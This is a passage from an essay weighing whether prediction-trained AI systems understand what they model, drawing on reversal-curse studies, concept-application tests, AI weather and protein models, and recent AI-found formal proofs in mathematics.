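This is good evidence that the models used the norms they received. Sceptics can reply that the prompt stated the norms and that training text contains many examples of people following stated rules. But a rule about bedrooms doesn't list every situation in which someone might be behind a door, so the model needs a modest amount of functional understanding to work out how the rule applies. The figure of 56 out of 57 doesn't measure how often models failed under the original norms, and the researchers calculated it to validate their test rather than to settle what models understand.

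People also fail altered tasks. A British visitor to Paris may look the wrong way before crossing the road out of habit, even though she knows which side the French drive on. She will correct the mistake as soon as someone reminds her. Models can be tested the same way, by reminding them that the task has changed. If a model then answers correctly, it had the ability but failed to use it. If it repeats the familiar answer, as ChatGPT did with "struther", the case for understanding is much weaker.

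An alteration can also make a task harder for everyone. In base nine, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 is one nine plus three. Most people who can add would be slower and make more mistakes in base nine, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand addition. A drop in a model's score is informative only if people who understand the subject wouldn't show the same drop, or if the altered task is no harder than the original. Reversed norms meet the second condition fairly well, since walking in is no harder than knocking.

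### Facts asked backwards

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recall a fact in the reverse of the order they had learned it, a simple change that seemed to expose a serious gap. GPT-3 models were trained further on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. For 30 of these facts, the training sentences always put the description before the name, in 30 different wordings. The largest model then named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but gave the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For another 30 facts, the sentences always put the name first. The model was right 50.0% of the time in the trained direction and never in reverse, when it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

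A person who had read thirty times that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne could surely say something about Hawthorne. If a model trained on that statement can't, a sceptic will conclude that it learned which words follow others but nothing about a composer.

However, the models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports the same contrast in a later experiment. After ordinary training on a set of facts, a model answered only 1% of reversed questions correctly. It answered all of them correctly when the facts came just before the question. So these models could make the inference, but training had stored the facts in a form they could use in only one direction.

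Next-token training makes this likely. When a sentence puts the description before the name, training on it adjusts the probability the model gives the name after the description, but does not require the model to produce the description from the name. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training on one direction alone leaves the weights that would store the other direction at zero.

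The models fail at prediction here as well as understanding. Berglund and colleagues note that when a fact appears in one order in a large body of writing, it is more likely to appear in the other order too. An ideal predictor would use this regularity. They also included other facts in both orders so that the models could learn the pattern, but it didn't help. The result doesn't affect the claim about perfect predictors, but it is evidence against the expectation that ordinary training will find every regularity that would lower the loss.

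"The Reversal Curse" also tested GPT-4 on real people. The model could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it identified the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is less clear evidence than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text. One of Nonzero's readers found that Google's Gemini could not name Pfeiffer's son until told he was a famous film star. Another suspected that companies fix such examples once they become well known, which would be a reason to use invented facts.

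People have a milder version of the problem. A third reader remarked that naming a state from its capital is easier than naming the capital from the state. Berglund and colleagues cite research showing that people have more trouble recalling sequences backwards, but they know of no human case as stark as the one they report. A hint usually removes a person's difficulty, which suggests that the person has the knowledge but can't easily reach it.

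Recent evidence suggests that this is now also the better description of leading models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer questions about it in both directions and in different wordings. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but not when the questions were multiple choice. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, and it helped most with obscure facts and reverse questions.

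Ordinary next-token training still leaves accuracy on reversed facts near zero, though, as Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They then trained networks to restore hidden parts of sentences. On invented facts about celebrities, this raised accuracy to 86% for a version of BERT and 45% for a small Google model called Gemma. Accuracy fell back to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

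Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at the networks' activations, and the results support the sceptic. If a network represented "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A" as a single fact, we would expect its activations for the two sentences to be closely related. But they were far apart, and a linear probe couldn't distinguish the step from a fact to its reverse from the step to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the networks stored two separate entries, although a more complicated connection between them is possible. So a model can pass the reversal test by memorising each fact twice, and its answers will look the same as if it had understood the relation.

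Other methods also produce correct reversals. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) studied a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. That model reversed facts at every amount of training data tested. These results suggest that the reversal curse comes from left-to-right training rather than from prediction in general.

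A reversal test also needs carefully chosen questions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not always give a valid reversal. "Ines is Dana's parent" implies that Dana is Ines's child, but not that Dana is Ines's parent. A model that always swaps the names would do well on badly chosen questions.

### Defining a concept and then using it

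A model can recite a definition that it has read hundreds of times, so Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could also use the concepts they defined. They call a failure to do so "potemkin understanding", after the façades known as Potemkin villages. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognised that it didn't.

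The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then did three kinds of task using the concepts it had defined correctly. When deciding whether an example fitted the concept, the models were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is guessing.) When producing an example that met certain conditions, or editing one so that it did or didn't fit the concept, they were wrong 40% of the time.

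A sceptic can say that these models, like the fourth candidate in the leap-year exam, had learned what a definition looks like but little about the concept it defines. Defenders will answer that a model that classifies 72% of examples correctly has learned something about the concept. Under the paper's formal definition, one wrong answer about any case means that f is not f*, and very few people would meet that standard for a concept such as irony.

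The researchers did not give the same tasks to a comparison group of people. They judged from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. That judgement is convincing for the poem but less so for psychology, where the models had to recognise biases in posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I Overreacting" and behavioural scientists supplied the right answers. Hanson's students and DeLong's B-grade answers also suggest that many people can produce a definition they can't apply. If so, defining a concept is poor evidence of understanding it in people too. Mancoridis and colleagues considered this objection and set a stricter test, requiring a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Its later answers were only modestly better under this requirement, so a few correct applications did not reliably predict the next one.

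A second test helps distinguish a wrong idea of a concept from an unstable one. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and was then asked, in a separate conversation, whether the output was an example. Someone who mistakenly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables would write faulty haikus but would also accept them as haikus. GPT-4o's answers conflicted with its outputs about 32% of the time and Claude 3.5's about 30%, which is hard to explain as a consistent misunderstanding. The rate was less than 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and about 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which both had training in step-by-step reasoning. Yet DeepSeek-R1 still got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong, so consistency and correct use evidently don't always improve together.

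All these models are old now, so the percentages may not describe current ones. The test is still useful because memorised text can help more with one part than the other. A second attempt would help to interpret a failure. GPT-4o could recognise that its own word didn't rhyme, so in that case it had some of the relevant knowledge but didn't use it while writing.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

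*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether leading models that succeed at a simple task can do it again, as a person counting five coffee mugs normally can. The exam has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in their wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

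The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. To pass a family, a model had to answer all four questions correctly on each of four tries, which makes sixteen right answers. By this measure the same five models averaged 86%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on every answer, it would pass only

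0.97^16 ≈ 0.61

or 61% of the families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. That looks less like random slips and more like weakness at particular tasks.

All five could also answer every question correctly at least once in four tries. This is weaker evidence than it seems for defenders of the models, who can argue that the models have the ability but apply it unreliably. A model that guesses between two possible answers will be right at least once in four tries 94% of the time. With retries, 12 of the models each passed at least 98.5% of families, but the least reliable of them passed only 18.6% when it had to be right every time. Lucky guesses may explain part of this gap.

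The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. One could make a similar exam for people out of optical illusions, but their wrong answers about which line is longer wouldn't show that they don't understand length.

Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 73% of the wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, most commonly misjudging positions, directions or paths and miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. A person with poor eyesight might also miscount objects while understanding the question, so these errors are weak evidence about whether learning to predict text leads to understanding. The 228 questions without pictures are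 more relevant. Rojas also reports that the researchers keep 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people find easy, but people are not perfectly consistent either. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares people and models on questions about values. When the wording changed but the meaning didn't, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of nine models did so every time. Questions about values have no agreed right answers, and people may change their minds for good reasons, so a changed answer isn't the same as miscounting mugs. The comparison does show that consistency alone is a poor sign of understanding, since even a program that answers "14" to everything is perfectly consistent. The ninth model, Scout, repeated its answers about 93% of the time when a question came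 up again, which was more often than people did. Yet it gave contradictory responses to opposing statements about personality 21% of the time.

Reliability matters most to those who say that imitation can be as useful as understanding. If a program gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would complete a 23-step task slightly less than half the time. That lower success rate may not bother someone who wants a single answer and can check it, but it will matter to someone who wants the program to work unsupervised for a day, whatever they think about understanding.

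### What each test rules out

The tests rule out different kinds of imitation, so passing several of them is better evidence of understanding than passing the same kind of test repeatedly.

| Test | Imitation that a pass makes unlikely | Who accepts a pass, and as what |
|---|---|---|
| Exam or convincing essay | Writing without the usual vocabulary and facts | People who ask only for usefulness, where the work resembles the exam |
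| Altered task | Repeating the familiar answer | Those who link prediction to understanding, as evidence for it; sceptics who complain of word association, if the change is new and people manage it |
| Reversed fact | Recall that works in only one direction | Those who link prediction to understanding; sceptics may suspect two stored entries |
| Definition, then application | Reciting a definition | Both of these groups, as evidence of functional understanding; people who ask only for usefulness need just the application |
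| Repeated tries and close variants | Lucky guesses and reliance on one wording | Nearly everyone, as evidence of reliability; fewer as evidence of understanding |

People who think understanding requires grounding can accept all five as evidence of skill with language and still ask what connects the words to things. Block's machine could pass every test in the table by looking up its replies, but no one could build a system that stores enough of them. For real models, the greater risk is that a published test ends up in the training text of later models. A machine-checked proof of an open problem avoids that risk because no published proof exists for the model to reproduce.

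### When understanding means experience

Some people would not accept any result in the table. One Nonzero reader wrote that understanding is a kind of experience, and that if we don't require experience, we might as well say a thermostat understands when to turn the heat on. The newsletter's author replied that defining understanding this way makes it pointless to discuss whether AI systems have it.

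Another reader gave a good example in the form of a joke. A sighted man, a blind man and a language model walk into a bar, where the blind bartender gives free drinks to whoever best conveys to him what it is like to see. Suppose the blind man has been blind from birth but has read a lot of poetry, and the sighted man is very bad with words. The model wins with a beautiful description of a sunset, and the blind man comes second. The sighted man, the only one of the three known to have seen a sunset, comes last after saying that it's sort of orange.

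If the bartender asked harder questions, such as whether orange is closer to red or to green, or whether the moon looks larger near the horizon, the blind man could still learn the answers, because people have written them down. The blind man couldn't name the colour of a card the bartender held up. But a camera connected to a simple program could, and few people think such a device experiences orange. The bartender can only observe words or actions, so someone who believes a system could produce these without experience has no reason to change their mind.

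People who hold this view can still treat a model's behaviour as evidence that it doesn't understand. One reader who believes that real understanding involves subjective experience agreed that nobody can prove whether language models have it. He still thought that their failures on unfamiliar mathematical problems proved that they had no command of what the words meant. On his view, solving those problems would remove that objection but would not show that a model understood.

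## Prediction without theory in weather, protein and genome research

Weather and protein research can test the claim that imitation is as useful as understanding more fairly than an essay could, because researchers can check predictions without first defining understanding. Within a few days of a hurricane forecast, the storm has either come ashore in Florida or it hasn't, and biologists can check a predicted protein structure in the laboratory. Both fields also have well-established theory, so researchers can compare predictors that use the theory with predictors that have only learned from data. They can often work out what should happen in situations that are new to both kinds of predictor.

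### Learning the weather from its past

A conventional weather model starts from the present state of the atmosphere and solves the equations for moving air and heat on a supercomputer. An AI weather model gets no equations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, describe the usual method. Let x(t) be a long list of temperatures, winds and pressures around the globe at time t. A neural network NN receives this list and has to produce the list for some hours later:

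x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

The step Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Training compares the network's output with the weather that followed, using about 40 years of records, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. For a ten-day forecast in six-hour steps, the network runs 40 times, with each output becoming the next starting point. A language model generates text in much the same way.

Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, in the season up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. The center's forecasters could already draw on the model's predictions, which they began using in 2025. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the average gain over earlier models is a full day, so a three-day forecast is now as good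 as a two-day one used to be. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that when Hurricane Isaias formed in October, conventional models first predicted a path towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle.

The model has no such lead in predicting the strength of storms, where it has only matched the official forecasts. Its predictions also fluctuate more. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September, it had the smallest errors overall, but its forecast swung back and forth while the official one moved steadily in the right direction. Someone deciding whether to evacuate an island might reasonably prefer the steadier forecast, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

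Theory also contributed to this success. As an official at the center points out in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), physics-based models built the baseline on which the AI models trained. Observations since 1979 do not cover the wind at every point above the Pacific, so the standard record, ERA5, combines the available observations with a physics model that fills the gaps. The network's training data therefore contain a good deal of theory, even though the network itself has none.

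Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that a less faithful copy of the atmosphere can give better forecasts. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly and spread to larger scales. This "butterfly effect" limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, and AI weather models mostly lack it. They can also run in reverse: a network trained to predict past weather did so with some skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a forecast. Predicting backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase the traces of earlier weather, and a physics model run backwards soon produces nonsense. A video plays backwards as easily as forwards, and the researchers ask whether the networks have learned the atmosphere's dynamics or only something like a video of it.

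They trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. The AI model Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version shows no butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The one-hour version shows something like the effect, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days, so the less realistic version is better for forecasting several days ahead. The hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, each adding some error, but the missing detail also seems to matter in itself. In a simplified artificial atmosphere, networks that took very short steps but were never trained on the small-scale motions still behaved largely like the coarse ones. The networks learn the average influence of small motions on large ones and avoid the errors that come from tracking them.

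### Taking away the strongest storms

Forecasting next season's weather is a fairly easy test, since most of it resembles weather in the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) set a harder one. They removed from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. (Stronger storms have lower central pressure.) This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full record, and on a record with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

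In a typical case, Hurricane Lee of 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts by each of the two comparison groups predicted that the storm's pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong tropical storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and none of their forecasts went below 980 hectopascals in five days. When the researchers started these networks from storms that were already very strong, the forecasts drifted back towards the strengths in the training data. The output did not indicate that these forecasts were less reliable than the rest.

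Yet the same networks forecast global weather, weaker storms and even the paths of the strong storms as well as the others did. Their average scores did not reveal the problem because strong storms are rare, just as a language model's average loss hardly depends on whether it can name the murderer.

Networks trained without any strong tropical storms could not learn to forecast them from weaker ones. Sun and colleagues also trained networks without the strong storms of a single ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These networks did forecast strong storms in that basin, though less well than networks trained on the full record. For 3 of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, they did about as well. What they had learned about strong storms in other basins therefore applied there too. Storms outside the tropics didn't help the networks forecast strong tropical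 ones, although they remained in every training set and some had pressures just as low. Those storms draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, while tropical storms draw theirs from the heat that condensing water releases, and the winds relate to the pressure differently.

Theory does allow that last step. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical storm approximately satisfy

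g × slope = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed, r the distance from the centre, g the acceleration due to gravity, and f a number that depends on latitude. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. Near the centre of a strong storm, the term fV is small, so at a given distance a slope four times as steep means winds about twice as fast. A meteorologist can apply this to a storm stronger than any on record.

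FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The networks trained on the full record violated it just as badly but still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, so the violation does not explain why the other network failed. In this case a network could be useful even if its forecasts violated the relevant physics, provided its training data included similar storms.

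FourCastNet is an old model, and some later ones reproduce such relations better. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested recent models that produce a range of possible forecasts. The best of them placed storms more accurately than Europe's leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 that they could compare. Its peak winds were too weak, but stronger winds went with lower pressure almost as closely as in the reference data, with a rank correlation of −0.83 compared with −0.88. Its training had not required it to get this relation right, because each variable at each place was scored separately. But the model had strong storms in its training data, so this result adds nothing to what Sun and colleagues found about extrapolation.

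A different kind of model, which generates rainfall patterns, may do better. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), the developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, from the model's training data, and it still produced storms more extreme than any it had trained on. However, they gave it the first part of each storm's rainfall and a signal to generate something extreme, and a forecaster gets no such signal.

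### Breaking records

In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and three colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models beat AI models at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models predicted too few records, and the more extreme the record, the more they underestimated its intensity. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues argue in *Beyond the record* (2026) that this doesn't show that AI models can't extrapolate, because the ones tested gave a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error.

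Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 °C or 44 °C, and the local record is 42 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 40 °C. Its squared error is 16 either way, while a forecast of 44 °C would have a squared error of 0 or 64, which averages 32. In cases like this, even an ideal forecaster that minimizes expected squared error never predicts a record, and its forecast is too low whenever one occurs. Someone who examines only record-breaking days will conclude that the forecaster can't predict extremes.

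A fairer comparison uses models that give a range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% to 45% of record temperatures over land in 2022 were higher than every forecast in the European physics-based set, compared with 9% to 17% for one AI model and 11% to 21% for another. On 19 July 2022, when parts of Britain passed 40 °C for the first time, every physics-based forecast made for London three and a half days earlier was too cool.

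Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that AI models scored better than the physics-based system for record heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. For heat far beyond the old record, the AI models' penalties were 55% to 62% lower two days ahead, but only 28 observations were that extreme. The gain came mostly from fewer false alarms, and when extreme heat did occur, three of the four AI models did worse than the physics-based system. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise finds that whether AI or physics-based models rank higher depends largely on the choice of score, and that the single-forecast models it compared contain about the same amount of information.

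These studies do not contradict the experiment with the missing storms. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London, but the models had trained on data from the whole globe, including places such as Seville that had already reached it. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point themselves. Most local records are probably more like a strong storm in an unfamiliar ocean than a storm stronger than any in the data.

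### Changing the conditions on purpose

Researchers can also disturb a model's atmosphere and compare the response with theory. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) describes adding a steady source of tropical heat to Pangu-Weather, which had not been trained on anything similar. Nearby winds formed the textbook pattern, and large waves spread from the heat source towards higher latitudes. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes giving four AI models the correct values of one variable, such as temperature, partway through a forecast. Two of the models adjusted the other variables sensibly, but one performed badly and became unstable in one setting.

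*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) tested eight AI climate models on a much bigger intervention, warming the entire ocean surface by two and by four degrees. According to physics, the air over the sea should warm by about the same amount and the air over land by more. Two of the models came fairly close to this. Others predicted too little warming over land, and three predicted that the land would get colder. In the same experiment, most of the AI models were more accurate than a conventional climate model on the climate since 1979, but most of that period was in their training data.

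Whether a model used physical equations did not separate good answers from bad. One of the two successful models combines a network with some of the equations, but the other learned everything from data. The second model may have had some help, because its developers fill in made-up sea temperatures over land, and these rose along with the real ones. Still, someone choosing among the models by how well they reproduced the past could easily have picked one that cools the continents when the sea warms. This is a serious defect for users of climate models, who mostly want to know about conditions that have never occurred.

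### A molecule that should no longer fit

Proteins are chains built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and the sequence largely determines the shape into which a chain folds. The successful programs predict this shape using evidence from evolution instead of calculating it from the forces between atoms, although that calculation is possible in principle. Suppose a positively charged amino acid sits next to a negative one in the folded protein, although they are far apart along the chain. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless another mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across thousands of related proteins, and a program can infer from this pattern that they touch, without any knowledge of electric charge. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* explains that AlphaFold2 and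 similar programs use such signals along with known structures.

Other models learn from sequences alone, by predicting hidden amino acids. The probabilities they assign can indicate whether a mutation is harmful. If a model gives the usual amino acid at some position a probability of 0.6 and the mutant 0.003, the mutant is 200 times less likely, and there is a good chance that it damages the protein. But an amino acid may also be rare at that position merely because no ancestor happened to have it.

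Newer programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein and a small molecule, such as a drug, fit together. On a standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecule within two ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position 80.5% of the time. That is very useful if it holds for new drugs, but *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that the accuracy of such programs depends strongly on how closely the test case resembles something in their training data, whichever way success is measured.

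In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the amino acids that line a binding site so that the molecule should no longer fit, in some cases by filling the pocket with bulky ones. The programs often still put the molecule in the same place, an error that a chemist could avoid by knowing only that two atoms can't occupy the same space.

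The test is somewhat unfair to the programs because they have to place the molecule somewhere, since "it doesn't bind" is not a possible answer. Most of the altered protein also still resembles natural relatives that do bind the molecule. The training data consist of structures that researchers managed to determine, so almost every example shows a molecule that did bind. A program could get all of these examples right by learning where such molecules usually go. But drug designers often want to know what will happen if they change the molecule or the protein, and these programs are weakest at predicting that.

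A predicted structure can be useful without being accurate, though. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, AlphaFold2's structures had looked worse than experimental ones at showing how known molecules bind. But when researchers used both kinds of structure to search for new molecules, they found about as many with each, and of similar quality.

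Imitation has its best chance in genome research, because no theory lets researchers calculate from physics whether a newly written genome will produce a living thing. In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues used language models trained to predict the next letter of DNA to write complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. A success rate of about 5% would be far too low for medical diagnosis, but it is very good for a laboratory that can make all the designs and keep the ones that work. Researchers can identify those by testing them on bacteria, whether or not the model understood virology.

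### Ptolemy's circles and Mercury's orbit

In the second century, the astronomer Ptolemy described each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre travels round a larger one. He chose the sizes and speeds to fit past observations, and people used his system to predict the planets' positions for some 1,400 years. We can learn little from its success about what moves the planets, because enough circles can approximate any repeating path, even a square one. The network that predicted orbits almost perfectly but implied absurd forces similarly matched the paths without identifying their cause.

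Ptolemy's method needs a long record of each planet, so it cannot predict the path of a newly discovered body. In January 1801, Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, now classed as a dwarf planet, and followed it for about six weeks before it disappeared in the Sun's glare. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew that a body orbiting the Sun follows an ellipse almost exactly, and he used this to calculate Ceres's orbit from those few weeks of observations. Astronomers found Ceres again in December, close to where he had predicted.

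AI weather models have an advantage over Ptolemy because they can apply what they learn from one ocean to another. They do best when something similar has happened somewhere in their data, and in those cases they can be more useful than the theory. They have more trouble with storms more extreme than any in the data. Results are mixed when researchers deliberately change the input, perhaps depending on whether the change sets off familiar processes. A patch of heat in the tropics sends out waves of a kind found in the training data, but the data contain nothing like an ocean four degrees warmer or, for protein models, a binding pocket that someone has filled in.

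Defenders of imitation can reply that theories also fail outside their range, and often inside it. Physics-based weather models rely on many approximations that people have tuned to past observations, because no computer can simulate every cloud. These models missed about 40% of the record temperatures in 2022. A simple statistical correction, learned from past errors, reduced that share to roughly the AI models' level.

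A theory also doesn't show where it will fail. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity to explain irregularities in the motion of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of the position he gave. Mercury's orbit also turned slightly faster than Newton's law predicted, by about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In 1859, Le Verrier proposed that another unseen planet, later called Vulcan, was orbiting close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for it for decades, and several thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's theory of gravity explained the discrepancy in 1915.

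## What AI's recent mathematical results show about prediction

The search for Vulcan lasted so long partly because a failure could always mean that astronomers had looked in the wrong place. Mathematicians can check a proof more decisively, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. In November 2026, AI systems proved two famous conjectures in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

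The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the conjecture that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, except those at the negative even numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof's 17 million lines of Lean, which several independent checking programs had accepted. In 1979, Leslie Valiant conjectured that VP ≠ VNP, meaning that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute a large matrix's permanent, a quantity closely related to the determinant. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November, both with Lean versions.

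### Old tricks and a new proof

*The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, published in The New Atlantis in 2024, described a common sceptical view. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expected language models to keep improving as statistical approximations of what people already knew, but not to make another great leap.

The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are hard to reconcile with that view. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

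determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

With 20 rows, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, but to prove that none exists, one has to rule out every possible circuit, including all those that nobody has thought of. Anthropic's proof shows that for large n, a circuit for n rows needs at least

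exp(c (log n)^(4/3))

operations, where c is a positive constant. A fixed power of n can be written as n^k = exp(k log n). However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) multiplied by c eventually exceeds k log n, so the circuits must grow faster than any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker limit, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Text that only resembled a proof would almost certainly have failed Lean's check. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean version has roughly 73,000 lines. If each line independently had a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be 0.999^73,000, or about 10^−32. The system could correct mistakes that Lean reported, so the model may still have made many. But unlike the author of the empty essay, it could not stop at something that only sounded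 right.

From what Aaronson understands so far, both proofs end with diagonalisation, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book" and which Turing's proof about halting programs also uses. The step before it, a kind of compression, is much less familiar. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack a closely related question, so the models did not simply carry out the best-known published plan. The proofs could still be called recombination, but so could most human mathematics, since mathematicians also build new proofs largely out of known steps.

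### What the search contributed

These results don't show that learning to predict text was enough. The models had also been through post-training, and systems of this kind search at length and discard most of their attempts. In the Riemann case, Alpöge, a mathematician, guided the approach, although he says Claude was well ahead of him by the end. People seem to have played a smaller part in Anthropic's other proof. Faisal reports that an internal research model found the proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, and that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation.

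A simplified example shows how prediction and search can work together to find a proof. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and each step has ten plausible continuations, only one of which works. Trying every combination could take 10^100 attempts. A model that gives the right step a probability of 1/2 each time would write the whole proof about once in 2^100 attempts, or roughly 10^30, which is still far too many to try. Now suppose the proof splits into ten lemmas (intermediate results) of ten steps each, and Lean checks each lemma separately. The model would need about 2^10 = 1,024 attempts per lemma, or roughly 10,000 in total. Without the model, proving the same lemmas would take about 100 billion attempts.

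On average, the number of attempts is one divided by the probability that the model gives to the proof or lemma, which means that

attempts = 2^L

where L is the model's total log loss on it, in bits. Each bit of loss that training removes halves the search. This is a good reason to think that better prediction helped. But the formula also shows that a model with only a one in a thousand chance of writing a lemma can still prove it, because Lean identifies the attempt to keep, much as laboratory tests picked out the virus designs that worked. The example also assumes that somebody has already chosen the right lemmas. In real mathematics that is often the hardest part, and it is probably where a mathematician's guidance helps most.

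### Giving the base model more attempts

If search matters this much, a fair test of what post-training adds should let the base model search too. Post-training for mathematics is mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is automatically adjusted to make whatever led to right answers more probable. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared base models with versions trained this way. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often solved more problems. On one set of university-level problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

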